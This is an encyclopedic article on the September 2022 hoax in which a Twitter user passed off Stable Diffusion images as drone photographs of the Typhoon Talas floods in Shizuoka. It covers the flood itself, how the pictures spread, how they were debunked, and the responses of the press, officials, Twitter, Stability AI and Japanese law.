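# The AI-generated Shizuoka flood images of September 2022

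## The flood, the tweet and the poster's account

At 4:39 a.m. on Monday 26 September 2022, a Twitter user posted three AI-generated pictures of a flooded Japanese town and described them as drone photographs of flooding in Shizuoka Prefecture, on the Pacific coast between Tokyo and Nagoya. The user had made them with Stable Diffusion, an AI model that produces pictures from written descriptions. Typhoon Talas, known in Japan as Typhoon No. 15 of 2022, had brought record rain to the prefecture two days earlier and caused real flooding. Thousands of people shared the pictures before the user admitted, about 11 hours after posting, that they were fake. Journalists and fact-checkers in Japan, Taiwan and Britain then covered the case as an early example of AI-generated pictures passing for news photographs in a disaster.

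### The storm of 23 to 24 September

Talas was a weak typhoon, with a central pressure that never fell below 1,000 hectopascals and winds that peaked at 18 metres per second, according to Nakano, Kitamura and Kashimoto (2022) in *Flood damage around Shimizu Ward, Shizuoka City due to Typhoon No. 15*. The damage came from a band of storms well ahead of the centre, which drew in very moist southerly air and stayed over the same districts for hours. Early on 23 September, forecasters expected up to 150 millimetres of rain in the next 24 hours in the wettest places. The gauge at Ikumi, in Shimada city, went on to record 544 millimetres in 24 hours and 125 in one hour, according to Ushiyama and Kitamura (2023) in *Characteristics of Heavy Rainfall Disaster in Shizuoka Prefecture*. Eight of the weather agency's 28 stations in the prefecture broke their three-hour rainfall records, in data going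 back to 1976 at the oldest stations.

Most of this happened at night. According to the Shizuoka Local Meteorological Office's preliminary weather report on the typhoon (2022), forecasters issued 16 alerts for record short-term rain between 9:48 p.m. and 2:40 a.m., each marking at least 110 millimetres in an hour. By the time the storm's centre passed closest, around midday on the 24th, the rain had stopped and the sun was coming out over Shizuoka City.

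Three people died. In Kakegawa, a slope behind a house gave way and crushed the ground floor of an outbuilding, killing a 45-year-old man. A 74-year-old man died near his truck on a flooded road in Fukuroi. In the mountain town of Kawanehon, a man in his seventies drove into a gap where the road had collapsed. He had helped open an evacuation shelter and had then apparently gone out to patrol his district. Searchers found his body on 4 October.

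By 7 November the prefecture had counted 5,643 homes flooded above floor level and 4,348 flooded below it, according to figures cited by Nakano and colleagues. The worst flooding was in Shimizu Ward, the low-lying eastern part of Shizuoka City along the Tomoe River. Ushiyama and Kitamura warn that the prefecture's tables count some houses twice, once as flooded and once as structurally damaged, so adding the columns would overstate the total. They are confident that the total is in the thousands, and say this was probably the worst housing damage in the prefecture for 40 years.

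The lack of water was the longest hardship for many residents. Driftwood and other debris blocked the intake on the Okitsu River that supplies Shimizu, and about 76,300 households across the prefecture lost their supply, 74,300 of them in Shizuoka City. Most got water for washing and flushing back around 3 October, and drinkable water some days later. A landslide had also brought down two transmission towers and cut power to 117,430 households in the city, but all except 2,610 had it back by the evening of 24 September.

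The tweet appeared after the flood, while the emergency continued. Tens of thousands of households had no running water, a man was missing, and the scale of the damage was still unclear. Even on 28 September, two days after the tweet, the prefecture had counted only 1,820 homes flooded above floor level, about a third of the eventual figure. The national mapping authority drew up no estimated flood map for this storm, and by the end of October no public body had published a full account of which areas had flooded. The public lacked an aerial view of the flooding, which may have helped the pictures pass as real.

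The fake images also reached people who were already receiving real photographs of the flood. Motoki Fujii's laboratory at Shizuoka University (2023) asked school pupils how they had obtained information during the storm. Social media came third, after television and smartphones and far ahead of radio, newspapers or the municipal loudspeakers. A university student interviewed by the laboratory described being sent a photograph of a house flooded above floor level, with motorbikes standing in water about waist-high. Anyone who had received a few such photographs had little reason to find another image of a flooded street strange.

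### A tool about a month old

Stability AI, a start-up, had released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It was free to use, and people could run it on their own computers. Its developers had trained it on a vast collection of captioned images from the internet, from which it learned which shapes and colours tend to go with which words. Given a prompt, which is a user's written description of what to draw, it starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a matching picture. The training came before the storm, so the model had no information about what happened in Shizuoka that September and could draw only on a general impression of the place from older pictures.

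Other companies kept tighter control of similar systems. OpenAI opened DALL-E to the public that same September but did not release the underlying software, and Google withheld Imagen altogether, citing the risk of misuse. The trade site Journalism.co.uk drew these contrasts in *Is AI text-to-image technology blurring the lines between fact and fiction?*, an article published in the weeks after the hoax. It reported that Stability AI hoped people would use its software ethically and legally, and considered users responsible for how they used it. People had already put the software to worse uses. An August 2022 entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes 4chan users making pornographic fakes of celebrities with the model, which had reportedly leaked on the message board before its release.

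### From the post to the admission

The caption was two short sentences. The first presented the pictures as drone photographs of the flooding in Shizuoka Prefecture, and the second called it "really too horrible", in the translation printed by Journalism.co.uk. The Japanese is more casual. The second sentence opens with *maji de*, slang for "seriously", and trails off in dots, like a remark from a bystander who has just seen something shocking. The tweet included no link, no appeal for help or money, and no named town that a local reader could have checked. The mention of a drone explained the high viewpoint and implied that someone had been there with a camera.

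Some copies of the tweet are dated 25 September, including the one in Ma's *The Warning in Shizuoka's Fake Flood Photographs*, an article for the Taiwan FactCheck Center. This is probably because the tweet was posted at 4:39 a.m. in Japan, when it was still 25 September in Europe and the Americas.

People who thought the pictures were real reposted them with expressions of sympathy. Ma reports that some concluded from them that the flood had killed or injured a great many people, though the caption claimed far less. Local journalists also shared the images, according to Journalism.co.uk. Other users then enlarged them and objected that the water flowed oddly and a roofline looked warped.

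That afternoon, in a reply beneath the original tweet, the user admitted that the pictures were AI-generated. He wrote that he had not expected them to spread so easily, and apologized to the people the flood had actually hit and to the public. The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national daily, reported that the admission came about 11 hours after the post, which would be around 3:40 p.m., while Ma gives 12 hours. Rounding could explain the difference, but the Yomiuri's figure is the better one to use because the newspaper spoke to the poster and gives the time of the tweet to the minute.

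A correction posted as a reply is easy to miss. Someone who saw the pictures in a retweet, or in a copy posted elsewhere, would see the correction only by opening the original tweet and reading the replies. Ma writes that the pictures kept circulating on several platforms after the apology and that many people still believed them.

It is hard to say how widely the images had spread by then. The commonly cited figure comes from *Is AI text-to-image technology blurring the lines between fact and fiction?*, which reports that the tweet passed 5,600 retweets before people started to question it. The article gives neither a source for the number nor the time it was recorded, and no better-documented count has come to light. It is safe to say that the tweet had thousands of retweets, but the exact figure is less reliable.

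Even an exact retweet count would show only how many users shared the post with their followers. Many more people see a post than retweet it, and the count doesn't separate users who were taken in from those who were unsure or who shared the post to mock it or warn others.

In April 2016, about half an hour after an earthquake struck Kumamoto, in southern Japan, a Twitter user posted an ordinary photograph of a lion on a street corner and falsely claimed that it had escaped from the city's zoo. Users shared the tweet more than 20,000 times within an hour, according to *Disaster and Disinformation*, Nippon.com's review of a 2025 book by the journalist Jun Hori. The comparison with Shizuoka is imperfect, because the lion tweet appeared in the first panic after an earthquake and the flood pictures appeared before dawn two days after the rain. But it is evidence against the idea that the flood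 pictures spread so widely because they were made with AI. The software did save the poster from having to find a suitable photograph, and it meant that nobody could expose him by finding where the pictures had first appeared.

### What the poster told interviewers

Nearly everything known about how the pictures came about is based on the account of the man who made them. He spoke anonymously to the Yomiuri Shimbun, and *Disaster and Disinformation* mentions another interview, with Hori.

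The poster told the Yomiuri that he had been playing with Stable Diffusion before the storm, making pictures of food. For the flood images, he typed two English terms as a prompt, "flood damage" and "Shizuoka", and the model returned four images in about a minute. He discarded one because it looked unnatural and posted the other three. He said he wanted to fool people and was pleased as the likes came in. He had assumed that anyone who enlarged the pictures would realize they were fake. "I never thought so many people would believe them to be real," he said. He expressed regret, said he would accept being held accountable, and hoped others would learn from his mistake how much trouble acting on a whim can cause.

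The poster's account of his method is credible because it is specific, it fits what Stable Diffusion could do in September 2022, and other people could test it by typing the same words. He told Hori much the same story, saying that he had no specialised knowledge of flooding and needed about a minute. Unseen Japan, an English-language site about the country, gives the time as "less than three minutes", which is consistent with that. The agreement between the interviews adds less support than it seems to, because the poster is the source for both.

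If the prompt held only those two terms, the poster never asked for a drone photograph. The model happened to produce scenes from above, and he invented the drone afterwards to explain them. Without the caption he wrote, which made the false claim, the pictures would have been illustrations of an imaginary flood.

The interview is weaker evidence of his motive. He gave it after the exposure, when he had good reason to make the hoax sound thoughtless, and parts of his account are in tension. He said he wanted to fool people and discarded the least convincing picture, which suggests he was trying to be believed, but he also said he expected everyone to zoom in and spot the fake, as if it were a game. These could both be true if, at half past four in the morning, he had in mind a trick that would last a few minutes. He may also have thought of the second explanation later. The interview does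 not show whether he would have confessed if other users had not already begun to find faults in the pictures. He also could know no better than anyone else how many people believed him, or whether any of them acted on it.

### A deliberate falsehood and a prank

Writers on false information commonly distinguish between what people spread knowingly and what they spread in error. A disaster leaflet from the Fukuoka Prefectural Police uses a Japanese word for each: *nise-joho* is false information sent out on purpose to confuse people, and *go-joho* is false information that spreads through a misunderstanding. In English, the deliberate kind is called disinformation. "Misinformation" often means only the mistaken kind, but here it means any false information, whatever the sender knew.

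The original tweet was disinformation, whether or not the interview is trustworthy. The man had typed the prompt himself, so he knew that no drone had taken the pictures, but he wrote that one had. An hour later, a sympathetic stranger who believed the pictures retweeted them with the same caption. That retweet was misinformation but not disinformation. The difference is what the sender knew, which can't be determined by examining the images.

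The evidence suggests that one man acted alone, however, whereas "disinformation" tends to imply an organised campaign with a purpose beyond the post itself. The published reports describe one person, one tweet and three pictures made in a minute or so, and mention no second account pushing the same story and no political message. The Fukuoka Prefectural Police leaflet also warns of bogus appeals for donations and of disaster posts whose pictures lead to pornographic sites, but this tweet did neither. The man also owned up the same day, under the same account, which an organised operation would have had little reason to do.

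Most of that argument relies on a lack of evidence, and nobody outside Twitter could have examined the account's records. But a prank easily explains everything on record, and the poster confessed to one. He told a national newspaper that he had meant to deceive people about a disaster in which three people had died. The admission was against his interest, because it bore directly on whether he had broken the law. He could have called the pictures an experiment, or claimed that he had found them somewhere and believed they were real.

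## How the images were shown to be false

The poster admitted the hoax on the day he posted the pictures, but other people had their own reasons for calling them fake. Twitter users pointed to visual errors. The Japan Fact-check Center (JFC), a new non-profit that checks online claims, made similar pictures itself and questioned the prefecture. A detection company examined the images the following year. How much each check could prove depends partly on how the software makes a picture.

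### From random noise to a flooded street

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a system that makes pictures by removing noise. During training, the software takes a captioned picture and mixes in random noise, like the static on an untuned television. If x is the picture and ε the noise, the mixture is √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε, where a runs from nearly 1 (an almost clean picture) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). A neural network receives the mixture, the caption and the noise level, and estimates ε. The training program compares this estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can separate noise from picture quite well, which requires a lot of information about what pictures with a given caption usually look like.

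To make a new picture, the software starts from static alone. The network estimates the noise in it, the software removes part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, typically some dozens of times. Early steps settle the broad layout, such as where water meets land, and later ones fill in roofs and leaves. The prompt steers every step. The network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

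estimate used = estimate without prompt + g × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The user can set g, commonly to about 7. A higher value makes the picture match the prompt more closely but tends to make it look less natural. Different static produces a different picture, which is how the poster got several flood scenes from one prompt.

The words "flood damage" in the prompt push the picture towards muddy water and half-covered buildings, and "Shizuoka" pushes it towards whatever tended to appear in pictures with that name in the caption. The image generator does not use a map or compare the result with a real place, so the picture can look like a Japanese town although no town has those streets. It also does not calculate how water flows. Because it has no plan of the houses, a roof can look right tile by tile and still bend along its length.

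### Enlarging the pictures

Some Twitter users spotted the fakes because a roofline was warped and the water flowed unnaturally. According to Ma, JFC also found strange reflections, lines that made no sense, and flooded streets with no cars or utility poles.

A camera could not easily produce the bent roof or the reflections, so they are better evidence than the missing cars and poles. A wide-angle lens can bow straight lines, but it bows all the lines in that part of the frame, so it would not explain a single warped roof beside straight ones. Most Japanese streets have overhead cables, and after the real flood in the Torisaka district of Shimizu Ward, Ushiyama and Kitamura saw signs that the water had moved cars. The absence of cars and poles is therefore improbable, but a genuine photograph of farmhouses and fields might show neither.

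The best-known signs of AI generation at the time were little help with these flood images, because few human details are visible from the height of a drone. Brendan Paul Murphy, a lecturer in digital media at Central Queensland University, advised journalists in *Is AI text-to-image technology blurring the lines between fact and fiction?* to look closely at people's hands, ears, eyes and teeth. Chen Jun-cheng, an AI researcher at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, told Ma that generated people sometimes had four or six fingers. Murphy also suggested looking for duplicate shadows and lighting that was wrong for the scene, which are more useful checks for a landscape.

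Inspection also depends on people looking closely. Errors a few pixels wide disappear on a phone screen, and thousands of users had shared the tweet before doubts about it spread. People can also mistake real photographs for fakes. Compression smears fine detail, so someone determined to find flaws in a genuine flood picture could probably find some.

### Making similar pictures

JFC then entered almost the same prompt as the poster's into a website running Stable Diffusion. Ma gives JFC's terms as "flood disaster" and "Shizuoka". The resulting pictures resembled the poster's in their reflections, the colour of the water and the green trees.

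JFC's results showed that anyone could make such pictures from a couple of words, which was not widely known in September 2022, but they did not show that Stable Diffusion had made these three. The model was trained on photographs of real floods, so its floods look like real ones, and a genuine drone photograph of muddy water among green trees would also have resembled JFC's results. A shared mistake, such as the same kind of impossible reflection in both sets of pictures, would be some evidence that the model made these three, but the similar colour of the water is almost none.

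A much stronger test, which Ma does not describe, was possible in principle. Someone with the poster's exact prompt, settings, software version and seed (the single number that generates the starting static) could have regenerated his pictures almost pixel for pixel.

Ma dates JFC's check to September 2022, which would put it within four days of the tweet and quite possibly after the poster's admission. If JFC already knew which program he had used and what he had typed, its result supports his account of the method but is not an independent discovery. Ma's own organisation, the Taiwan FactCheck Center, also used an image generator to debunk a viral picture of ice crystals on the Songhua River in China.

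### Comparing the pictures with the flood

JFC also asked the prefectural government about the pictures. Officials replied that some areas had flooded, but not enough to submerge villages as the pictures showed, and that the water had already receded. University researchers' surveys, most of them published later, allow a closer comparison between the pictures and the actual flooding than was possible that week.

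Akihisa Kitamura of Shizuoka University used footage from the prefecture's live cameras to estimate when the Tomoe River overflowed. In *Estimating the Time of Overflow from Live-Camera Footage of the September 2022 Flood*, Kitamura explains that the water at the Kusunoki camera stopped rising at 7.26 metres, and that at 3 a.m. on 24 September the reflection of a light ran unbroken from the river onto the road. Both signs suggest that water was spilling over the bank. Kitamura puts the overflow between 2 and 4 a.m., so it had ended at least 48 hours and 39 minutes before the tweet.

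Most of the water drained quickly. Ushiyama and Kitamura report that by about 9 that morning it had gone from a spot in Torisaka where it had been around two metres deep, although a lower place nearby still had about 10 centimetres of muddy water. At noon, about 20 centimetres remained in Katoshima, another part of the city, down from a peak of about 80.

Kitamura measured flood depths along the lower Tomoe from 24 to 27 September and was still working there when the tweet appeared. The deepest reading was 2.70 metres, in an underpass beneath the bullet-train line at Kitawaki-Shinden. That reading does not represent the surrounding area, because the road there dips along an old river channel. Readings nearby were between 1.5 and 2 metres. The map in *Flood Depths in the Tomoe River Basin*, by Shizuoka University's natural hazards centre, marks another underpass at 2.14 metres. Its highest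 reading away from the underpasses is 2.08 metres.

A larger survey found somewhat deeper water. Yamamoto and Koba measured flood marks at about 1,150 points over 18 days between October 2022 and November 2023 (*Damage Investigation of Flood Disaster in Tomoe River Basin of Shizuoka City*, 2024). The greatest depth they recorded was just under 2.5 metres, in places including Torisaka and neighbouring Ouchi. They estimate that 816 hectares of the Tomoe basin flooded.

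The depths alone do not prove the pictures false. Two metres of water will cover a front door, and the official hazard maps had allowed for even deeper water at the places Kitamura measured. A local resident who knew those maps might have found the fake scenes more believable.

Ushiyama and Kitamura found no houses around the Tomoe that the flood had swept away or knocked down, which fits the prefecture's denial. According to Koyama (2023), in *River Flooding in the Lower Tomoe Basin Caused by Typhoon No. 15*, the river's embankment held, and water came over the top where tributaries joined. The timing also casts doubt on the claim that the images were drone photographs. The overflow happened in the dark, the sun rose at about half past five, and by nine the water had left much of Torisaka, so a pilot would have had at most a few hours of daylight to photograph those streets under water.

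The caption gave neither a town nor a time. The images were posted on the 26th, after the water had receded, but genuine photographs taken at dawn on the 24th could also have been posted that late. The timing therefore rebuts only the impression that the flood was still going on. Measurements along one river cannot rule out a scene somewhere else, and by 30 September the prefecture had counted overflows at 27 places on 25 rivers. On whether the scene was elsewhere in the prefecture, the prefecture's denial is better evidence than the surveys because officials were collecting reports from the whole area, though their count of flooded homes was still far from complete.

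Kitamura lists the spread of fake drone pictures and the lack of real aerial photographs as two of the distinctive features of the disaster.

### The NABLAS test

In 2023 NABLAS, a Japanese AI company, ran the Shizuoka pictures through its program for detecting generated images for the broadcaster TBS. The program rated them as very probably fake and marked the areas that most affected the result in red and yellow. TBS also supplied real images of Typhoon Lan, which struck Japan in August 2023, and the program classed them as genuine. NABLAS had a commercial interest in AI. Its head, Kotaro Nakayama, said in a July 2023 presentation, *Generative AI and Countermeasure Technology*, that it sold AI consulting, development and training.

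The poster had confessed nearly a year before the broadcast, so the broadcast was more a test of the program than of the pictures. It used only two pictures, one fake and one real, and a program that guessed at random would classify both correctly a quarter of the time.

The reliability of a "fake" result depends on what share of fakes the program catches and what share of real pictures it wrongly flags. As a hypothetical example, if a program caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of real pictures, then in a batch of 10,000 pictures containing 100 fakes, it would flag 90 fakes and 495 real photographs. About 85% of the flagged pictures would be real. The TBS demonstration gives neither rate. It also does not show how the program would perform on images from newer models, or on copies that several platforms had compressed in turn.

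The poster made the pictures in September 2022 with an early version of Stable Diffusion. Some retellings of the broadcast wrongly say that he used Stable Diffusion XL, which Stability AI did not release until 2023.

### The admission and the checks that have aged

The admission is much stronger evidence than any of these checks because it came from the account that had posted the pictures, and the man behind it named the program and the words he had typed. People sometimes claim other people's hoaxes, but JFC's results show that his method worked. Reuters had similar evidence about a supposed 1956 photograph of a lost civilisation in Antarctica, which it traced to Tim Boucher, a Canadian. Ma recounts that Boucher told the agency he had made it with DALL-E 2.

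The visual errors and the prefecture's reply would probably have been enough, even without the admission, to conclude that the pictures did not show Shizuoka, but they would not have established which program made the pictures.

Visual inspection has since become much less reliable for still pictures. In November 2025 the Japan Fact Check Center (2025) warned that news organisations and local governments had published AI images by mistake. An opinion article on PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, makes the same point about video and sound, and adds that people increasingly suspect real disaster footage of being AI-generated. Some fakes still contain obvious errors. In August 2026 a video of fireworks shaped like the cartoon character Chiikawa drew more than two million views. The Japan Fact Check Center noticed that the character's outline stayed still in the sky while new fireworks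 rose past it, and that the people and boats below never moved. A detection tool also rated the video as probably AI-made.

JFC's method of making similar pictures has lost most of its value because current generators can imitate almost any ordinary scene. A convincing imitation is therefore weak evidence of where a particular picture came from.

Fact-checkers can now sometimes look for a mark left by the image generator. When a Facebook post showed a Nepalese town before and after a flood in August 2026, Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, ran both pictures through OpenAI's verification tool. It found SynthID, an invisible watermark, in each, which identified them as made with OpenAI's software. A reader looking only for flood damage could easily have missed that the "before" picture was also fake. A case more similar to the Shizuoka one involved two aerial views of the Bangladeshi city of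 Chattogram under water. Islam, in *2 AI-generated images circulated as flood scenes from Chattogram*, reports that someone had created or edited both with Google's AI tools.

A watermark is good evidence that an image was AI-generated, but the lack of one shows little. Many image generators don't add watermarks, and people who run a model on their own computers, as Stable Diffusion users could in 2022, can often remove the code that adds them.

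Where there is no mark, fact-checkers may use detection software instead. After a typhoon, VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025) relied on such tools to conclude that a picture of flooded communities in Cebu, in the Philippines, was AI-generated. As with the NABLAS demonstration, a correct answer about one picture does not show how often the tool is wrong. No one can calculate a success rate from published fact-checks either, because they leave out the fakes that nobody noticed.

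Checking a picture against dates and places has remained more reliable, because it does not depend on how good the generator is. After a debris flow on the border between Nepal and China on 26 August 2026, a video spread of an elephant rescuing a person from the flood. The Japan Fact Check Center used a reverse image search to find copies of the same footage that were already online on 9 August. The center could not clearly classify some of the clips circulating that week as AI-made or real, but it established that they were older footage and did not show the events in their captions.

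## How the press, officials, platforms and law responded

Newspapers and fact-checkers did most of the correcting. Prefectural officials answered JFC's questions. The published accounts describe no action by Twitter or the police.

### Newspapers and fact-checkers

The Yomiuri Shimbun reported the hoax on 27 September, the day after the tweet, and got the poster to explain how he had made the pictures. The Shizuoka Shimbun, the regional daily, also covered the case. These stories could reach people who never saw the poster's apology. In 2016 the rumour of an escaped lion in Kumamoto lasted two days, until a local newspaper debunked it, according to *Disaster and Disinformation*. The Shizuoka correction came sooner, largely because the poster confessed.

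The flood pictures were among the first claims JFC examined, as it had only just started work. Daisuke Furuta became its editor-in-chief in September 2022. In a 2026 presentation, *Fact-Checking in Practice and Its Challenges*, he said the newsroom works independently of its parent body, the Safer Internet Association. JFC produced about ten items a month at first and now produces more than 40, counting videos.

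Furuta argues that a fact-check can slow a rumour and remains useful afterwards because rumours come back. People who search for a false claim may also find the correction ranked above it. In the Shizuoka case, these later benefits probably mattered more, because copies of the pictures kept circulating after the poster confessed.

Some journalists may have helped to spread the pictures. *Is AI text-to-image technology blurring the lines between fact and fiction?* states in a single sentence that the images tricked even local journalists into resharing them. It gives no names, employers or links, and no named case has come to light elsewhere. The claim is plausible, since reporters in the area were following the flood on Twitter. But retweeting a picture from a personal account is much less serious than printing it in a newspaper, and there is no evidence that any news organisation published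 the pictures as real.

In the same article, Murphy, the digital media lecturer, recommended the traditional methods of seeking several sources and checking dates and locations. The article also suggests that newsrooms stop taking pictures from social media and rely on reputable photographers, and it notes that few British newsrooms had trained their staff to deal with AI images. Murphy's advice would have worked here, because the tweet gave no location and a reporter could have asked the poster for one. Giving up social media pictures would have left newsrooms with fewer images of the Shizuoka floods, because much of the flooding was brief and residents with phones were often the only people able to photograph it.

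Japanese newsrooms had already encountered false images related to disasters. In February 2021, a doctored image circulated of Katsunobu Kato, then chief cabinet secretary, smiling after an earthquake off Fukushima.

### The prefecture and the city

Ma reports that the prefecture told JFC, a fact-checker, that the flooding had not submerged villages and said it hoped the public would stay calm about the fake pictures. This is the only official appeal on record. It reached the public through JFC, and there is no sign that the prefecture also issued it as a statement.

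Shizuoka Prefecture was publishing damage bulletins for the press several times a day. *Damage from Typhoon No. 15, Bulletin No. 10* (2022) describes the situation at 10 a.m. on 26 September, a little over five hours after the tweet. It does not mention the pictures, but it shows that every river was back to normal, no weather warnings or evacuation orders remained in force, and the only shelter still open held three people. A journalist who compared the bulletin with the tweet would have had good reason to doubt that whole villages were under water that morning.

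Shizuoka Prefecture's *Damage from Typhoon No. 15, Bulletin No. 12* (2022), issued at 6 p.m. the same day, also does not mention the pictures, although the person who posted them had confessed more than two hours earlier. The prefecture's disaster newsletter of the following day, *The Heavy Rain Disaster Caused by Typhoon No. 15* (2022), does not mention them either. It covers the rainfall, emergency water supplies and financial help for people whose homes had flooded.

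By October the prefecture was warning residents about frauds unrelated to the AI-generated images. In *Rebuilding Lives after the Typhoon No. 15 Disaster* (2022), a newsletter of 13 October, it described people towing away flooded cars without permission and then demanding large fees. It also warned of overpriced, shoddy repairs and of door-to-door collectors who kept the donations. The prefecture may have warned about these frauds and not the images because the frauds cost flood victims money.

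The prefecture may have mentioned the pictures elsewhere, such as on social media. If it did not, its staff had more urgent things to do. On the morning of the 26th, much of Shimizu still had no running water, and the search for the missing man in Kawanehon continued. At 10:25 the prefecture asked the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, for help.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) later advised public authorities to check claims within their own field and actively publish the facts. *The Circulation of Information Online during Disasters* cites an earlier expert panel's findings that false rumours usually subside once accurate information spreads, and that corrections from trusted bodies carry particular weight. By that standard, one line in the evening bulletin would have been worthwhile and taken almost no effort. The argument against it is that the poster had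 already confessed, and that an official denial might have introduced the pictures to people who had never seen them.

Furuta raises a different difficulty, that a government checking facts has to decide who looks for suspect claims, who chooses which ones to examine and who answers critics. It also risks looking like a censor. The arrangement in Shizuoka avoided most of these problems because the prefecture supplied facts about its own territory and JFC decided what to do with them.

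*Review of the Response to Typhoon No. 15* (2023), Shizuoka City's final report on the disaster, includes a chapter on how the city gathered, shared and published information. The chapter criticises the city's own communications from 24 to 26 September, when residents could not get adequate information about flooding, blocked roads, water supplies or the progress of repairs. It found that the city had relied too heavily on its website and social media, and had done too little for people who did not use the internet. The three fake pictures are not among the problems it lists.

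The city called out its own drone team at 9 a.m. on 24 September and had flown 28 missions by 22 October, but the reviewers judged that the drone surveys had started too late to give the emergency headquarters a quick overall picture of the damage. The city's log of its main public messages up to 7 October lists no release of drone pictures. Publishing some on the 24th or 25th would have given people something to compare with the fakes, and might have made them less interested in a stranger's supposed drone photographs.

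The reviewers proposed, among other remedies, that the city's publicity team read social media to learn what residents needed. The chapter includes no procedure for checking whether posts are true. A fake picture of a flooded village could mislead the team, particularly in the first hours, when it has little other information.

### Twitter's rules and Community Notes

The poster apologised in a reply to the original tweet, so Twitter had not removed that tweet in the about 11 hours before he confessed. Neither Ma nor Journalism.co.uk mentions a warning label or a limit on sharing. Twitter could have reduced the tweet's reach without telling anyone, but thousands of retweets suggest that any such limit came late or had little effect.

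Twitter's 2020 policy on synthetic and manipulated media could have applied to the tweet. It covered fabricated images and images presented in a false context, but Twitter could justify a label or removal only if the material was also likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm. The Shizuoka pictures were fabricated and the caption was false, so the decision would have depended on the likely harm. A moderator could reasonably have found a risk to public safety while people in the prefecture were still missing or without water. Another could have answered that the tweet didn't tell anyone to do anything and that the floodwater had already gone.

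Twitter introduced a second policy, on misinformation in a crisis, in May 2022. Under it, the company could put a warning over a false post, stop recommending it and switch off retweets. Twitter's definition of a crisis included widespread threats to life and health, which would fit a severe flood, but the company began with armed conflict, particularly the war in Ukraine, and planned to add other emergencies later.

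Users in Japan also had no way to attach a correction to the tweet. Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, was still a trial in the United States, and Twitter did not begin showing notes worldwide until December 2022. People who spotted the warped roofline had to post their objections as ordinary replies and tweets, which were not shown with the pictures when the tweet was shared.

The writer of a Japanese Birdwatch note later cited the case as a precedent. The note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), was about a different picture, in which a person in the background had an unnaturally bent body. The writer concluded that the picture was probably AI-generated. It was fairly harmless, the writer said, but people could easily attach such images to natural disasters and spread them as malicious rumours. The note linked to a Shizuoka Shimbun article as a real example.

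On 1 June 2023 one user rated this proposed note helpful and ticked "clear" as the reason. The system shows a note publicly only when enough raters with differing views find it helpful, so a single rating does not establish that ordinary users ever saw it. The note does show that at least one person still regarded Shizuoka as the standard example eight months after the images appeared.

### Stability AI and responsibility for the model

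Stability AI's position was that responsibility lay with the user, and the licence for Stable Diffusion made users accountable for the pictures they generated. It also prohibited certain uses, including generating or spreading verifiably false information "with the purpose of harming others".

The hoax may not have broken that term. The pictures came with a verifiably false claim, but the poster said he had wanted to fool people and collect likes, which is not obviously the same as intending to harm them. Even a clear breach would have made little practical difference, because Stability AI could not see what people typed into copies of the model on their own computers. There is no record of the company trying to enforce the licence against him.

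When TBS covered the case in 2023, Stability AI sounded more regretful than it had a year earlier, calling the use of its software for fake flood pictures very regrettable. The company had intended the software to make work easier and give designers ideas for things like posters and interiors.

There is a good argument for holding the user responsible. The prompt was harmless, and someone preparing a leaflet on flood safety might type the same words. The deception was in the caption, and only the poster knew both that the pictures were artificial and that he would present them as real.

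The objection is that this leaves nobody able to prevent the next hoax. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse certain prompts, keep records and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Once a developer releases the model, as Stability AI did, it cannot recall or alter the copies people have. The developer therefore last has real control when it decides whether to release the model, and on this view it should bear some responsibility for foreseeable misuse. Google withheld Imagen because of the risk of misuse, which shows that the danger was foreseeable at the time.

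The objection is sound about open release in general, but weaker in this case. A server-based service would have had no obvious reason to block the poster's two search terms. Its records might have helped trace the pictures, which would have been useful if the poster had not confessed. Preventing the pictures would have required a ban on realistic images of disasters in real places, and a determined user could still have posted an old photograph of another flood.

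### The offence of obstructing business by deception

Japanese police have used the offence of fraudulent obstruction of business, *gikei gyomu bogai*, against disaster hoaxes. Article 233 of the Penal Code applies to anyone who obstructs another's business by spreading false rumours or using deception. In 2022 the maximum penalty was three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. "Business" includes regular work done without profit, such as running a public zoo. Japanese courts have accepted a risk of obstruction as sufficient, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the work stopped. They must still prove intent, which can include knowingly accepting that the work might suffer.

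The offence protects people's work, so someone who deceives thousands of people about a disaster commits it only if the lie disrupts someone's work or threatens to. It makes no difference whether they used AI, an old photograph or words alone.

In the Kumamoto case, the lion photograph obstructed the zoo's work. Frightened people telephoned the zoo in large numbers, and staff could not easily publish a denial because the earthquake had knocked out its website. The Sankei Shimbun, in a report excerpted by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, pointed out that Roman letters on the kerb in the photograph suggested it came from abroad.

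Three months later police arrested a 20-year-old man from Kanagawa Prefecture, near Tokyo. *Disaster and Disinformation* describes this as the first arrest in Japan for spreading false information on social media. He said the tweet was a joke. The authorities dropped the case after he and his parents apologised to the zoo in person.

After the earthquake on the Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024, a company employee in Saitama Prefecture, also near Tokyo, posted that his family was trapped under a collapsed building. Police officers in Ishikawa Prefecture went to rescue them and found no damage. Police arrested the man on 24 July on suspicion of fraudulent obstruction of business, and he admitted hoping for a big reaction online. The link between the lie and the obstruction is particularly clear in this case, because officers spent time on a false report while people elsewhere were in real danger.

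The Shizuoka tweet resembled both cases in its deception and, by the poster's account, its motive, but it is much less clear whose work it obstructed. The caption didn't name a town or ask for help, so a rescue team would not have known where to go. No report mentions a surge of calls about the pictures to the prefecture, the city or the emergency services. The prefecture had to answer JFC's enquiry, but that is ordinary work for a press office. Its bulletins list 20 police officers and 15 firefighters on the search in Kawanehon at both 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. on the day of the tweet, so they show no sign that the pictures drew people away from it.

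A prosecutor could have argued that the law did not require actual disruption. Pictures of submerged villages, posted while officials were still counting the damage, might well have led worried relatives to ring town halls or officials to look for a place that did not exist. The poster would presumably have answered that he expected people to enlarge the pictures and realize they were fake. If a court believed him, prosecutors would have had difficulty proving that he accepted a risk to anyone's work. His remark to the Yomiuri that he had wanted to fool people would have counted against him, but it is much stronger evidence of deception than of obstruction.

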